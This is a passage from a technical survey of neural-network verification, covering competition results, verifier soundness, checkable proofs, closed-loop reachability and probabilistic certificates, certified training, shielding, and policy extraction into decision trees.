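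Other tools, including PyRAT, CORA, NNV and nnenum, compute regions that contain every possible output of each layer. These regions are more flexible than boxes because they record how different values depend on the same inputs. PyRAT uses branch and bound on the inputs for small problems and on the ReLUs for larger networks.

Many verifiers also search for a counterexample before they try a proof. A common method is projected gradient descent, which starts at some input and repeatedly moves it in a direction that lowers the utility, while keeping it within the allowed range.

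### The verification competition

In VNN-COMP, an instance consists of one network, one property and one time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances, and whoever proposes it sets the time limits, which can total at most six hours. For example, the limit was 20 seconds for each sentence-classification instance and 116 seconds for each aircraft instance. The tools run on rented computers of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. The organisers then scale the points so that each benchmark counts equally.

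Eight teams entered VNN-COMP, the neural network verification competition, in 2025, and one withdrew during the evaluation. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the next edition, held in Lisbon in July 2026, had 13 tools from 11 teams. α,β-CROWN won both years. Benchmarks are in the regular track if at least half the participants vote for them, and otherwise in the extended track.

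| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks, regular and extended | 16 and 9 | 24 and 6 |
| Instances in the regular track | 2,699 | 3,373 |
| Solved by α,β-CROWN | 2,575 (95%) | 3,164 (94%) |
| of these, proofs | 1,493 | 1,982 |
| of these, counterexamples | 1,082 | 1,182 |
| Solved by the runner-up | 2,437 (NeuralSAT) | 3,108 (vibecheck) |

These percentages are inflated because 1,080 of each year's instances come from one benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks have only 30 inputs and 128 ReLUs. α,β-CROWN solved all of them. Without this benchmark, it solved 92% of instances in 2025 and 91% in 2026. Other benchmarks are harder than average by design. The one based on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, leaves out every image that a basic bound can handle. On that benchmark, α,β-CROWN solved 129 of 200 instances in 2025 and 160 in 2026.

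So an engineer can't use the overall share to judge how likely a verifier is to succeed on a new network. The aircraft benchmark, ACAS Xu, shows progress more clearly because researchers have used it since 2017. It checks ten properties on 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances within the limit of 116 seconds per instance.

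An entry called SuperSimple gives a rough idea of how much branch and bound contributes. It searches for a counterexample, tries bound propagation with adjustable slopes, and stops if the bound is too low. In 2026 it found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor, so its lack of branch and bound doesn't explain the whole difference, but proofs clearly depend on α,β-CROWN's additional methods more than counterexamples do.

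The 2026 runner-up, vibecheck, was a new verifier that two researchers at Stony Brook University produced in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It came within 56 instances of α,β-CROWN and had no wrong answers in the regular track. Writing a competitive verifier no longer seems to take years, but few people will have read all of the code, so being able to check the answers independently matters more.

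### When the verifier is wrong

A wrong counterexample is easy to detect. In 2026, a tool called Agate received 955 of the competition's penalties, and its developer traced its invalid counterexamples to a late bug in the code that writes them out. Such a bug would not lead anyone to deploy an unsafe agent.

A wrong proof is more dangerous, and it is discovered only if someone finds a counterexample that the verifier missed, so the competition's error counts may be too low. To find more errors, some benchmarks contain instances whose answers the organisers know in advance. SAT ReLU turns 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable 3-SAT formulas into networks, much as in the hardness proofs. SoundnessBench hides counterexamples where gradient methods are unlikely to find them. In 2025 all 50 of its instances had a counterexample, yet CORA returned "true" for 18 and NeuralSAT for 12. α,β-CROWN found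 all 50 counterexamples, though its developers had designed the benchmark. In 2026 α,β-CROWN received its only penalty on an enlarged version of SoundnessBench.

Some tools are unsound by design. SobolBox samples many inputs, searches near the most promising ones for extreme outputs, and returns "true" if none of the outputs it found violates the property. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. SobolBox gave 55 or 437 wrong answers in 2025, depending on how strictly the organisers judged counterexamples.

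The gap between these two counts comes from rounding. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another, so they scored the competition twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, NNV had the top score under the strict rule, with 190 instances marked as proved. With the tolerance, 19 of those answers counted as wrong and its score fell to zero. (NNV's entry included a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may be part of the reason.)

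Allowing a tolerance loosens the constraints and so changes the problem: one verifier can correctly prove the original property while another correctly finds a counterexample to the loosened one. In 2026 the organisers therefore required a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly. If the output misses the forbidden region by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample can't be used to overrule another tool's proof.

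Rounding can also make a proof wrong. A verifier that adds up millions of numbers in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits, may compute a lower bound slightly above the true one. If the true minimum is 0.8, an error in the sixth decimal place is harmless when the floor is 0.7 but could decide the answer when the floor is 0.8. The standard remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which takes more time. PyRAT's developers claim that their tool is sound in this sense on ordinary processors. Rounding this way protects the verifier's own calculation, but Szász and colleagues' attacks would still work because they exploit the arithmetic of the deployed network.

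### Proofs that a small program can check

A verifier's errors matter less if the verifier outputs a proof that a separate program can check. For branch and bound, the proof lists the splits and, for each final case, the multiplier for each constraint.

In the running example, the split is at x = 0.5. On the left half, v₁ = 0 and v₂ ≥ 0, so U is at least 1. On the right half, the constraints on the second unit are v₂ ≥ 0 and v₂ ≥ x − 0.6. Multiplying each by 2 and adding them gives 4v₂ ≥ 2x − 1.2. Therefore

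U = 1 − 2(x − 0.5) + 4v₂ ≥ 2 − 2x + 2x − 1.2 = 0.8.

The verifier may have tried thousands of slopes and used imprecise arithmetic to find these multipliers, but the checker only confirms that the two cases cover every x and repeats one addition per case with exact fractions. If rounding made a multiplier slightly wrong, the checker gets a slightly lower bound and compares that with the floor.

In a deeper network, the proof must also justify the ranges of the hidden units, because the triangles depend on them. A proof with a billion cases takes a billion checks, so certificates don't remove the exponential growth. NeuralSAT's developers are among those working on such proofs. Ladner and colleagues still list mandatory proof output as a long-term goal, so the competition currently accepts a "true" answer without a proof.

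### Small perturbations and whole input ranges

Most image benchmarks involve small changes to particular pictures. One benchmark for vision transformers allows each colour value to change by at most 1/255 of its range. Another, MetaRoom, covers camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

Such a proof covers one neighbourhood of one picture. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 input values, so a neighbourhood of this size contains at most about one part in 10⁶⁴⁶⁸ of all possible images. This figure overstates the problem, because nearly all the other images look like random noise that no camera would produce. But the next photograph the camera takes will almost certainly lie outside every neighbourhood anyone has checked. A proof of robustness also doesn't show that the classification is correct, and the two vision transformers in the benchmark classify only about 60% of ordinary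 test images correctly.

A utility floor has to hold over the whole environment set, and verifiers have checked properties over similarly broad sets of inputs for much smaller networks. The ACAS Xu properties cover wide ranges of all five inputs. Another benchmark, cersyve, covers the entire bounded state space of several control tasks. Its networks have two to six inputs and roughly 1,000 to 4,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). α,β-CROWN solved all 12 instances in both years, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six.

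The largest network in the competition is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved all 18 of its instances, which allow changes to anywhere from a single pixel to the whole image. It solved only 125 of the 200 instances for the vision transformers, which have around 70,000 parameters each. That benchmark leaves out the easy cases, but size clearly isn't the only obstacle. Attention multiplies values that all depend on the input, and these products are harder to bound with straight lines than a ReLU is.

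Deployed language models present both difficulties. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, already had 175 billion parameters, more than 1,200 times as many as VGG16. The property one would want to prove about such a model would also have to hold for every prompt, not only for small changes to one.

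## Can a whole run of agent and environment be certified?

Each property in the ACAS Xu benchmark concerns a single output of the aircraft's network. One requires a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. In 2026 three verifiers settled every instance, but none of their proofs shows that the aircraft avoids a collision. The aircraft takes time to turn, and a second later the network reads new inputs and may choose a different manoeuvre.

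A run can go badly even if each decision in it is sensible. A car that brakes whenever an obstacle comes within 50 metres can still hit one, because at 130 km/h it needs about 80 metres to stop. To rule this out, a proof has to cover the whole closed loop of agent and environment.

### Total utility as a property of states

Let xₜ be the state of the environment at step t. The policy picks an action, the environment may add a disturbance, and together they determine xₜ₊₁. The agent earns r(xₜ) at each step, so its total utility over T steps is a sum, but most tools for closed loops reason about sets of states. These tools can handle the total if it is added to the state as a variable c, which starts at 0 and grows by r(xₜ) at each step. The floor then requires that no state the system can be in after T steps has c below τ. A requirement never to come within 500 feet of another aircraft has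 the same form, except that it applies at every step.

### Reachable sets

The reachable set at step t contains every state that can be reached in t steps from an allowed starting state under allowed disturbances. Computing it exactly is usually too hard, so reachability analysis computes a larger set that is sure to contain it. At each step, the analysis bounds the network's output, as a verifier for a single network would, then bounds the environment's response and uses the result as the input to the next step. If none of the computed sets contains a forbidden state, the agent passes.

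The over-estimate at one step feeds into the next, so it can grow. Suppose a car's deviation from the centre of its lane, x, starts between −1 and 1 metres. At each step the controller moves the car by u = −x/2, which halves the deviation. Interval propagation records that x is between −1 and 1 and u between −0.5 and 0.5, but not that u always has the opposite sign to x. It therefore adds the two ranges and gets −1.5 to 1.5 for the new deviation.

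A better method keeps u as a function of x. For a real network, it might prove only that u is within 0.05 of −x/2. The new deviation is then at most 0.05 more than half the old one.

| Steps | Largest deviation if u = −x/2 | Bound from intervals | Bound that keeps u as a function of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.325 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 7.6 | 0.13 |
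| 10 | 0.001 | 57.7 | 0.10 |

The last column settles near 0.1 because each step halves the existing error and adds 0.05. If the loop doubled the existing error instead, the same 0.05 per step would build up to more than 50 within ten steps. How well reachability analysis works therefore depends on the controller as well as the tool.

Current tools describe the sets with polynomials or many-sided shapes, which preserve the relations between variables. If the bounds are still too loose, the tools split the starting region, as in branch and bound.

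### Invariants, barriers and Lyapunov functions

Reachability analysis needs a new set for every step, so on its own it covers a fixed number of steps. An inductive invariant can cover any number. It is a set I of states that satisfies three conditions:

- Every starting state is in I.
- From any state in I, every possible next state is also in I.
- No state in I is forbidden.

In the lane example, the interval from −1 to 1 is an invariant if the lane is at least that wide, because a car whose deviation is in this interval has a deviation of at most 0.55 at the next step. Checking one step is therefore enough for a drive of any length.

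The set of all permitted states often fails the second condition. A car one metre from a wall at 130 km/h is in a permitted state, but it will crash. A suitable invariant for a car that brakes in time is the set of states in which the distance to the wall is at least the stopping distance. No method can always find such a set, because the problem is undecidable for runs of unlimited length.

Checking a proposed invariant I is also difficult, because network verifiers can't handle most environments and general logic solvers can't handle large networks. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Zhou and Tripakis, 2023) splits the work between the two. A network verifier determines which outputs the network can produce in a region of I, and a logic solver checks that those outputs keep the environment in I. If the check fails, the algorithm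 tries to disprove the invariant. If it can't, it splits the region and tries again.

A counter that should run 0, 1, 2, 3 and then return to 0 shows why regions are needed. At each step, the network outputs "add 1" or "reset". If the solver uses only the fact that both commands are possible somewhere in I, it has to allow for "add 1" at 3, which leads to 4. Treating 3 separately rules this out. This method took seconds for networks with two layers of 1,024 units, while checking everything at once timed out after an hour for all networks larger than two layers of 56. However, the user has to supply the invariant.

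A barrier function B describes an invariant by assigning a number to each state. In one common version, B(x) must be at most 0 at every starting state and above 0 at every forbidden state, and no single step may take it from 0 or below to above 0. The states with B(x) ≤ 0 then form an invariant.

A Lyapunov function V shows that the system also makes progress. V is never negative and decreases at every step until the system reaches its target. For any number l, the states with V(x) ≤ l form an invariant.

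A similar function can put a floor under total utility, even for an endless run. Suppose the agent loses ℓ(x) ≥ 0 at each step and we can find a V ≥ 0 such that

V(next state) ≤ V(x) − ℓ(x).

Summing this inequality over the run shows that the total loss is at most the starting value of V. In the lane example with u = −x/2, let the loss be the size of the deviation, |x|. Then V(x) = 2|x| works, because the next value of V is |x|, which equals 2|x| − |x|. The total loss is therefore at most 2, however long the drive.

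### When the environment is random

If gusts of wind follow a bell curve, an unlikely gust can push the car any distance, and no bounded set of states is an invariant. A proof can still limit the probability of failure. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, do this for agents that must reach a target without first entering an unsafe state. To show that the agent succeeds with probability at least p, they look for a continuous function V that satisfies four conditions:

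- V is at least 0 everywhere.
- V is at most 1 at every starting state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
- For some ε > 0, the expected value of V falls by at least ε in one step from every state outside the target where V is at most 1/(1 − p).

For p = 0.9, V starts at 1 or below and tends to decrease, but the agent can fail only if V rises to at least 10.

The bound comes from following V until the agent reaches the target or V reaches 1/(1 − p). V starts at no more than 1, never goes below 0, and falls by at least ε per step on average, so this takes at most 1/ε steps on average. The run therefore ends in one of the two ways with probability 1. Let q be the probability that it ends because V reached 1/(1 − p). These runs contribute at least q/(1 − p) to the expected final value of V, and the others contribute at least 0. But the expected final value can't exceed the starting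 value, which is at most 1. So q/(1 − p) ≤ 1, and q ≤ 1 − p. Since V is at least 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state, the agent reaches the target before any unsafe state with probability at least p.

(A random process whose expected next value never exceeds its present value is a supermartingale, so V is known as a supermartingale certificate.)

Suppose a robot starts in cell 1 of a corridor, with its charger in cell 0 and a staircase in cell 5. Each step takes it one cell towards the charger with probability 0.8 and one cell towards the stairs with probability 0.2. Let V = 3ˣ⁻¹, where x is the robot's cell. The expected value of V after one step is (0.8/3 + 0.2 × 3)V, or about 0.87V, so V decreases on average. V starts at 1 and would have to reach 81 for the robot to reach the stairs, so the probability of that is at most 1/81, or about 1.2%. The true probability is about 0.3%.

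If success has utility 1 and failure has utility 0, the certificate guarantees an expected utility of at least p from every starting state, but a single run can still fail. The method can't prove p = 1 when there are unsafe states, because 1/(1 − p) would be infinite.

### Learning the certificate

Nobody can guess V for most systems, so Žikelić and colleagues train a network to compute it. They first train the policy network by ordinary reinforcement learning. A learner then adjusts both networks to reduce a penalty for violating the conditions at sample states. The penalty can reach zero while V still violates a condition between the samples, so a separate verifier has to check all the states.

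The verifier covers the state space with a grid, so that every state is within a small distance h of a grid point. From a limit on how fast the outputs of the two networks and the environment can change as the state changes, it computes a number K. If V falls by more than hK on average at a grid point, it also falls on average at all the states around that point. For the conditions on starting and unsafe states, the verifier uses interval propagation on each grid cell. It adds any place where a check fails to the learner's samples and makes the grid finer, and the two programs repeat the process until V passes or time runs out.

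With a three-hour limit, the method certified success probabilities of 93.3% for a simple two-dimensional system, 92.1% for an inverted pendulum and 90.4% for a task with two obstacles. These are lower bounds, so the actual probabilities may be higher.

In a second experiment, Žikelić and colleagues started with policies that had much less training. When they kept the policies fixed and trained only V, they found no certificate for any of the three. When they trained the policy along with V, they certified 96.7% for the two-dimensional system and 80.9% for the obstacle task, but still failed on the pendulum. So finding a policy they could certify was easier than certifying the one they started with. The method can only confirm a guarantee or time out, so the failures don't show that the fixed policies were unsafe.

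The grid limits the method to small systems. With 100 points per dimension, a pendulum with two state variables needs 10,000 grid points, and a drone with twelve needs 10²⁴. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) extends the approach to systems that change continuously instead of in steps, and to requirements that the system stay in the target after reaching it. It again verifies the certificate with interval propagation, and its examples include an inverted pendulum with random disturbances.

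### What current tools can prove

ARCH-COMP, an annual comparison of verification tools, has a category for systems with neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) on 12 benchmarks. The systems have between two and twelve state variables, apart from one aircraft benchmark that also stores the last command. Most runs last between 0.4 and 40 seconds.

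| Benchmark | State variables | Length of run | Decisions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | 20 | Three tools proved it; immrax found a failure |
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 50 | All four tools proved it |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 50 | Two tools proved it, in 33 seconds and 58 minutes |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | 20 | Three tools found a failure |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 10 s | 500 | CORA proved it for a smaller starting region |
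| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | 40 | No tool proved it for the full starting region |

The difficulty depends on the number of decisions as well as the number of state variables. The cart and pole have only four state variables, but the controller acts 50 times per second, and each decision adds to the over-estimate. CORA reduced the starting region to 40% of its width in each dimension, which leaves less than 3% of its volume.

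Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the docking benchmark to its nonlinear requirement, a speed limit that depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. The margin is also very small, with a speed of 0.396 metres per second against a limit of 0.403 at the closest and fastest starting point. JuliaReach proved the requirement after halving the range of starting velocities. For the full region, simulations looked stable, but CORA's computed set grew too large to be useful.

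The way a controller is trained can make it much easier to verify. In a navigation task, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller with standard training and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. JuliaReach could verify only the controller trained on sets.

None of these controllers has more than about a thousand units. The 2025 edition used the same 12 benchmarks and had five tools (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*). The four tools that returned in 2026 solved almost the same set of instances as before. The main improvement was a faster JuliaReach.

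### Collisions that single-decision checks missed

The best-known closed-loop study of ACAS Xu is the older *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022). Bak and Tran set out to prove that the networks of an early prototype prevent collisions at all the speeds and angles they were designed for. Working backwards from each group of collision states, they computed the states one second earlier and kept those in which the network would have given the command that leads to the collision. They repeated this until no earlier states remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, the distance at which an encounter begins.

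To make certifying a whole run manageable, positions, speeds and headings were rounded before being passed to the network, so it had only finitely many possible inputs. Running the network on each of them replaced the usual bounds.

The search usually found a collision in less than a minute. Rounding might have caused the collision, so Bak and Tran replayed the encounter without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one case, the system's own aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the network turned it back. In another, the command switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn seconds before the collision, as the measured angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Both angles describe the same direction, but the network receives them as very different numbers.

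Random testing would probably have missed some of these cases. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters in which the aircraft were getting closer in altitude, and found only about seven collisions. In all of them, the system's own aircraft was flying at 343 feet per second or slower, whereas the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

Bak and Tran proved the system safe when the aircraft's own speed is between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, after checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. The proof covers only the version with rounding, but a manufacturer could deploy that version, and they suggest this as a route to certification.

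### Agents with memory

If an agent has memory, the state of the closed loop must include that memory. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) verifies such agents against requirements in linear temporal logic. As with the agents Akintunde and colleagues studied, the problem is decidable only if the number of steps is bounded.

Over-estimates can also accumulate in an agent's memory. In one example, two inputs a and b lie between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent adds ReLU(b − a) to a stored number, subtracts ReLU(a + b), and replaces any negative result with 0. The amount it subtracts is never smaller than the amount it adds, so the stored number stays at 0. But interval propagation allows an addition of 1 and a subtraction of 0 at every step, so its upper bound rises by 1 each time. Mixed-integer programming over all the steps together gives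 the exact answer, but it takes much more computation.

For requirements without a time limit, Hosseini and colleagues use two further methods. To disprove that the agent eventually reaches a goal, they look for a lasso, a run that returns to an earlier state without reaching the goal, so the system could repeat the loop forever. To prove that something always holds, they look for an invariant, for instance by collecting reachable states until another step adds no new ones.

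The second method was tested on three agents that balance a pole on a cart. For the agent with two layers of 16 memory units, it proved within 12 seconds that the pole stays up forever. The agent with one layer of 16 units failed, and two of the four checks on the agent with one layer of 32 ran out of time after 10,000 seconds. The successful proof assumes that the cart starts in the centre with the pole upright, so it covers far fewer starting states than the ARCH-COMP benchmarks do. It also replaces the curved functions in the pole's equations of motion with straight pieces.

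### If the model of the environment is wrong

The main objection to closed-loop proofs is that such simplifications can make the model wrong. The single pendulum in ARCH-COMP shows that even a small difference can matter. Three tools modeled a controller that updates its command every 0.05 seconds, and proved that this controller meets the requirement. Another tool, immrax, can only handle a controller that reacts continuously, and it found a failing run for that model. Both results can be correct because they concern different systems.

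A failure found in a simplified model is more convincing than a proof of safety in one. Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. A system that allows collisions under these conditions has a problem that better sensors won't fix. But their proof for fast aircraft doesn't cover an intruder that turns.

One reply is to include the model's error in the proof. Suppose the car's real position after each step differs from the model's prediction by at most d metres. The new deviation is then at most half the old one plus 0.05 + d, so the interval from −1 to 1 is still an invariant if d is at most 0.45. The errors don't accumulate, because the controller keeps correcting them. This is much better than Dalrymple and colleagues' bound, where any error could be fatal and the guarantee weakened with every step.

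The same approach works for supermartingale certificates. If V changes by at most L per unit of distance, a prediction error of d changes V's expected value by at most Ld, so the certificate remains valid if V falls by more than Ld on average in the model. Žikelić and colleagues instead treat the model's imperfections as random disturbances, which requires knowing their distribution.

Establishing d is difficult. Engineers can measure prediction errors, but the largest error they have seen may not be the largest possible, especially in states the system rarely visits. Choosing a very large d to be safe may make the floor impossible to meet. Bak and Tran point out that a faster intruder trying to cause a collision can defeat the system. If the model allows every manoeuvre such an intruder could make, there may be no policy that guarantees separation.

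Another reply is to monitor the error while the system runs. At each step, a simple program compares the predicted state with the observed one and switches to a backup controller if the gap is too large. In the lane example, it could switch at a gap of 0.2 metres, well below the 0.45 that the proof tolerates. If worn tyres make the predictions gradually worse, the backup takes over while the guarantee still holds. But a patch of ice might cause a gap of 0.6 metres in a single step, and a car at the edge of the interval could leave it before the monitor reacts.

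## Can an agent be built so that its floor is easy to prove?

The hardness results apply to verifiers that must handle any network. A developer has an easier problem because they can choose the network and need only one that works well and is easy to check. They can train the network so that quickly computed bounds are enough to prove the floor, let a verified fallback overrule it, or copy its behavior into a simpler kind of program.

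### Training on the bound

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it does on the training examples. To get a guarantee, we would ideally reduce the worst-case loss over all allowed changes to each example, but computing that is as hard as verification. Adversarial training instead uses the highest loss that a search, such as projected gradient descent, finds, which can be too low because the search may miss a worse change. Certified training uses an upper bound on the worst-case loss, which may be too high but is never too low.

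The bound usually comes from interval propagation. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the formula for one layer. For weights W and offsets b, an input box with centre μ and half-widths r becomes a box with centre Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU then maps both ends of each range. For a classifier, the last layer gives a lower bound on the correct label's lead over each rival, and the training program computes the loss as if all these lowest leads occurred at once.

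Training on this bound rules out some good agents. Suppose training can change the weight w in

U(x) = 1 − w·ReLU(x − 0.5) + 4·ReLU(x − 0.6),

which was 2 in the running example. The interval bound is 1 − w/2, so interval propagation can prove a floor of 0.7 only if w is at most 0.6. The true minimum is 1 − w/10, so every agent with w up to 3 meets the floor. Training that insists on the interval bound gives up all the agents between 0.6 and 3. That does no harm here, because a smaller w never lowers the utility, but in a real network the larger weights may be doing useful work.

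In practice, the loosest bounds have trained the best networks, even though a tighter bound should rule out fewer good ones. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes this to the loosest bounds being smoother and more continuous. The running example, with w = 2, shows how a tighter bound can cause trouble. A common rule in bound propagation puts a line of slope 1 under a ReLU if its input range reaches further above zero than below, and a line of slope 0 otherwise. If training moves the second unit's crease from just above 0.5 to just below it, the slope switches from 0 to 1 and the lower bound jumps from 0 to about −1, although the utility has hardly changed. The interval bound stays at 0 throughout. Jumps like this can interfere with gradient descent, which works by small steps.

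Networks trained only on interval bounds are easy to verify but not very accurate. The best recent methods therefore mix the two losses, with weight 1 − α on the attack and α on the bound, and run a full branch-and-bound verifier after training. De Palma also trains the certified network to imitate the internal features of an adversarially trained one. These are his results on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, for two networks of the same design:

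| Largest change to each colour value | Training | Correct on unaltered images | Correct under attack | Proved correct under every allowed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | adversarial | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| 2/255 | certified | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |
| 8/255 | adversarial | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0% |
| 8/255 | certified | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% |

(The last column covers the first 500 test images.) The adversarially trained network may well be robust on most of the images where attacks fail, but the verifier can almost never prove it. Certified training makes most of those proofs possible, but it lowers accuracy on unaltered images by 7 percentage points for the small changes and 23 for the larger ones. The drop relative to ordinary training is probably larger, because training against attacks also tends to reduce accuracy on unaltered images.

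Progress on the larger changes seems to have stalled. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned old and new methods equally carefully, with 300 trials per method on each benchmark. For changes of 8/255, plain interval training was still among the best methods when ordinary accuracy mattered most. They also found that researchers commonly tune their settings on the test images. Every method they compared did worse when tuned on separate images, so published figures for certified accuracy are probably too high.

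### Letting a fallback overrule the network

A second approach leaves the network alone and verifies something simpler. Suppose there is a fallback policy, such as braking to a halt, and a proven lower bound G(s) on the utility it will earn from any state s onwards. Let c be the utility earned so far. At each step:

1. The network proposes an action.
2. A switch considers every state s′ that might follow, and adds G(s′) to the utility the agent would have earned by then.
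3. If the total is at least τ in every case, the agent takes the proposed action.
4. Otherwise the fallback chooses the action.

If c + G(s) is at least τ at the start, it stays at least τ throughout the run. The switch checks that the network's actions keep it there, and the fallback's actions can't lower it below τ because G is a valid bound on what the fallback earns. When the run ends, there is nothing left to earn, so c is at least τ. The proof depends on the fallback, the switch and the model of the environment, but not on the network, so it holds regardless of the network's size or how it picks its actions.

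If the requirement is to avoid bad states, the switch only has to check that the fallback could still avoid them from every possible next state. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues introduced this method for learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) and called the switch a shield. Their program computes the shield in advance by solving a game between the agent and the environment. The program starts with all permitted states and repeatedly removes any state in which every action might lead outside the remaining set.

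Consider a robot on this grid:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | dry | ice | goal |
| 2 | dry | dry | ice | dry |
| 3 | dry | dry | lava | dry |

At each step the robot can stay put or move one cell up, down, left or right. On ice, it may slide one cell down the grid whatever it tries to do. The program first removes C3, the lava. It then removes C2, because any action there might end in the lava, and then C1, because any action there might end in C2. The other nine cells remain, since the robot can always stay put on a dry cell. If the network proposes a move from B1 to C1, the shield blocks it and the robot stays in B1.

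With nine cells and five actions, 45 checks prove that the robot never touches the lava. But the lava and the ice fill column C, so the robot never reaches the goal. Staying put is a safe default, but as with the parked delivery robot, it can guarantee only a floor that the robot would meet by doing nothing.

A less strict shield allows actions that carry a small risk. Suppose the robot slides on 5% of its steps on ice. If it crosses at C1, it reaches the lava only by sliding twice in a row, which has a probability of 0.25%. If it enters C2, the risk is 5%. A shield with a risk threshold of 1% allows the crossing at C1 but blocks a move into C2. A threshold of 0.1% blocks both. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes a tool that computes shields of this kind.

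Their definition of an action's risk assumes that the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards, so the threshold limits the risk of each decision, not of a whole run. A robot that carried goods back and forth across C1 would take a 0.25% risk on each crossing, and its probability of hitting the lava within 1,000 crossings would be about 92%. To guarantee a floor for the whole run, the switch would also have to track the risk already taken.

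### What shields have achieved

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on grid worlds, a simulated car, a water tank and the Atari game Seaquest. The car's policy was a network with three hidden layers that learned to drive round a block. Without a shield, the car was still crashing into walls at the end of training, while with one it never crashed and learned faster. In Seaquest, the player controls a submarine that must surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield enforced this rule and one other without changing the agent's score. Each shield for the grid worlds, the car and the tank took two seconds or less to compute.

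Pranger and Könighofer compared training with and without a shield on a slippery grid with lava. Shielded agents with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% earned high rewards early in training and had few accidents. The unshielded agents reached a reasonable reward but kept sliding into the lava throughout training. In a second grid, where another agent tried to catch the learner, the shield allowed no risk. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid capture.

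These are small problems, and the shields had accurate models. Pranger and Könighofer generate the model automatically from the grid's definition, so it is sure to match the grid. Their tool must list every state, so it only works on small state spaces. They call building a faithful model of other environments a formidable challenge.

### If the model or the fallback is missing

Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for an approximate model the main downside of their method, though they argue that it is unavoidable, because without one there is no way to know which actions are unsafe. The model can be rough as long as it includes everything the environment might do. If the real environment does something the model excludes, the guarantee lapses. (In their game, such an event counts as a win for the agent.)

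The switch also needs accurate information about the agent's current state. In the Seaquest experiment, the network's only input was the screen, but the shield read the depth and the oxygen level directly from the simulator. A real vehicle may have to get such information from a camera, often through another neural network, and then the proof depends on that network's accuracy.

Researchers have tried to learn the missing parts. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) fits a statistical model to data and uses it to make predictions with margins of error. The learned policy may act only while a backup controller could return the system to a known safe set within a fixed number of steps. The resulting guarantee is probabilistic, and running this check at every step takes up most of the training time. *RECREG* (2026) learns the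 backup policy as well. Its safety theorem holds for any task policy, but the shield relies on the current estimate of which states are safe, so the difficulty lies in getting that estimate right rather than in verifying the task policy.

If the floor requires the agent to succeed, the fallback must be able to succeed. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, 2026) combines a learned policy with a fallback that is known to reach the goal, and switches between them using the learned policy's own estimate of future reward. Under stated assumptions, the combination also reaches the goal and needs no additional model of the environment while it runs, but someone still has to establish that the fallback works.

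### Copying the policy into a decision tree

A decision tree picks an action through a series of tests, such as whether the pole is leaning more than two degrees to the right. Each path ends in a leaf, which usually specifies one action. The states that lead to each leaf form a box, so a verifier can check each box using a single known action instead of bounding a network's outputs.

Good trees are hard to find by trial and error, so *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) uses a trained network as a teacher. Its algorithm, VIPER, records the network's play and fits a tree to the recorded choices. It then runs the tree, labels the states the tree visits with the actions the network would have taken, adds them to the data and fits a new tree. States where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward get more weight. VIPER needed a tree of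 769 nodes to play Atari Pong perfectly, compared with 7,967 for an older method without these weights.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score | What they proved about the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | How far each of five game states can change before the action does |
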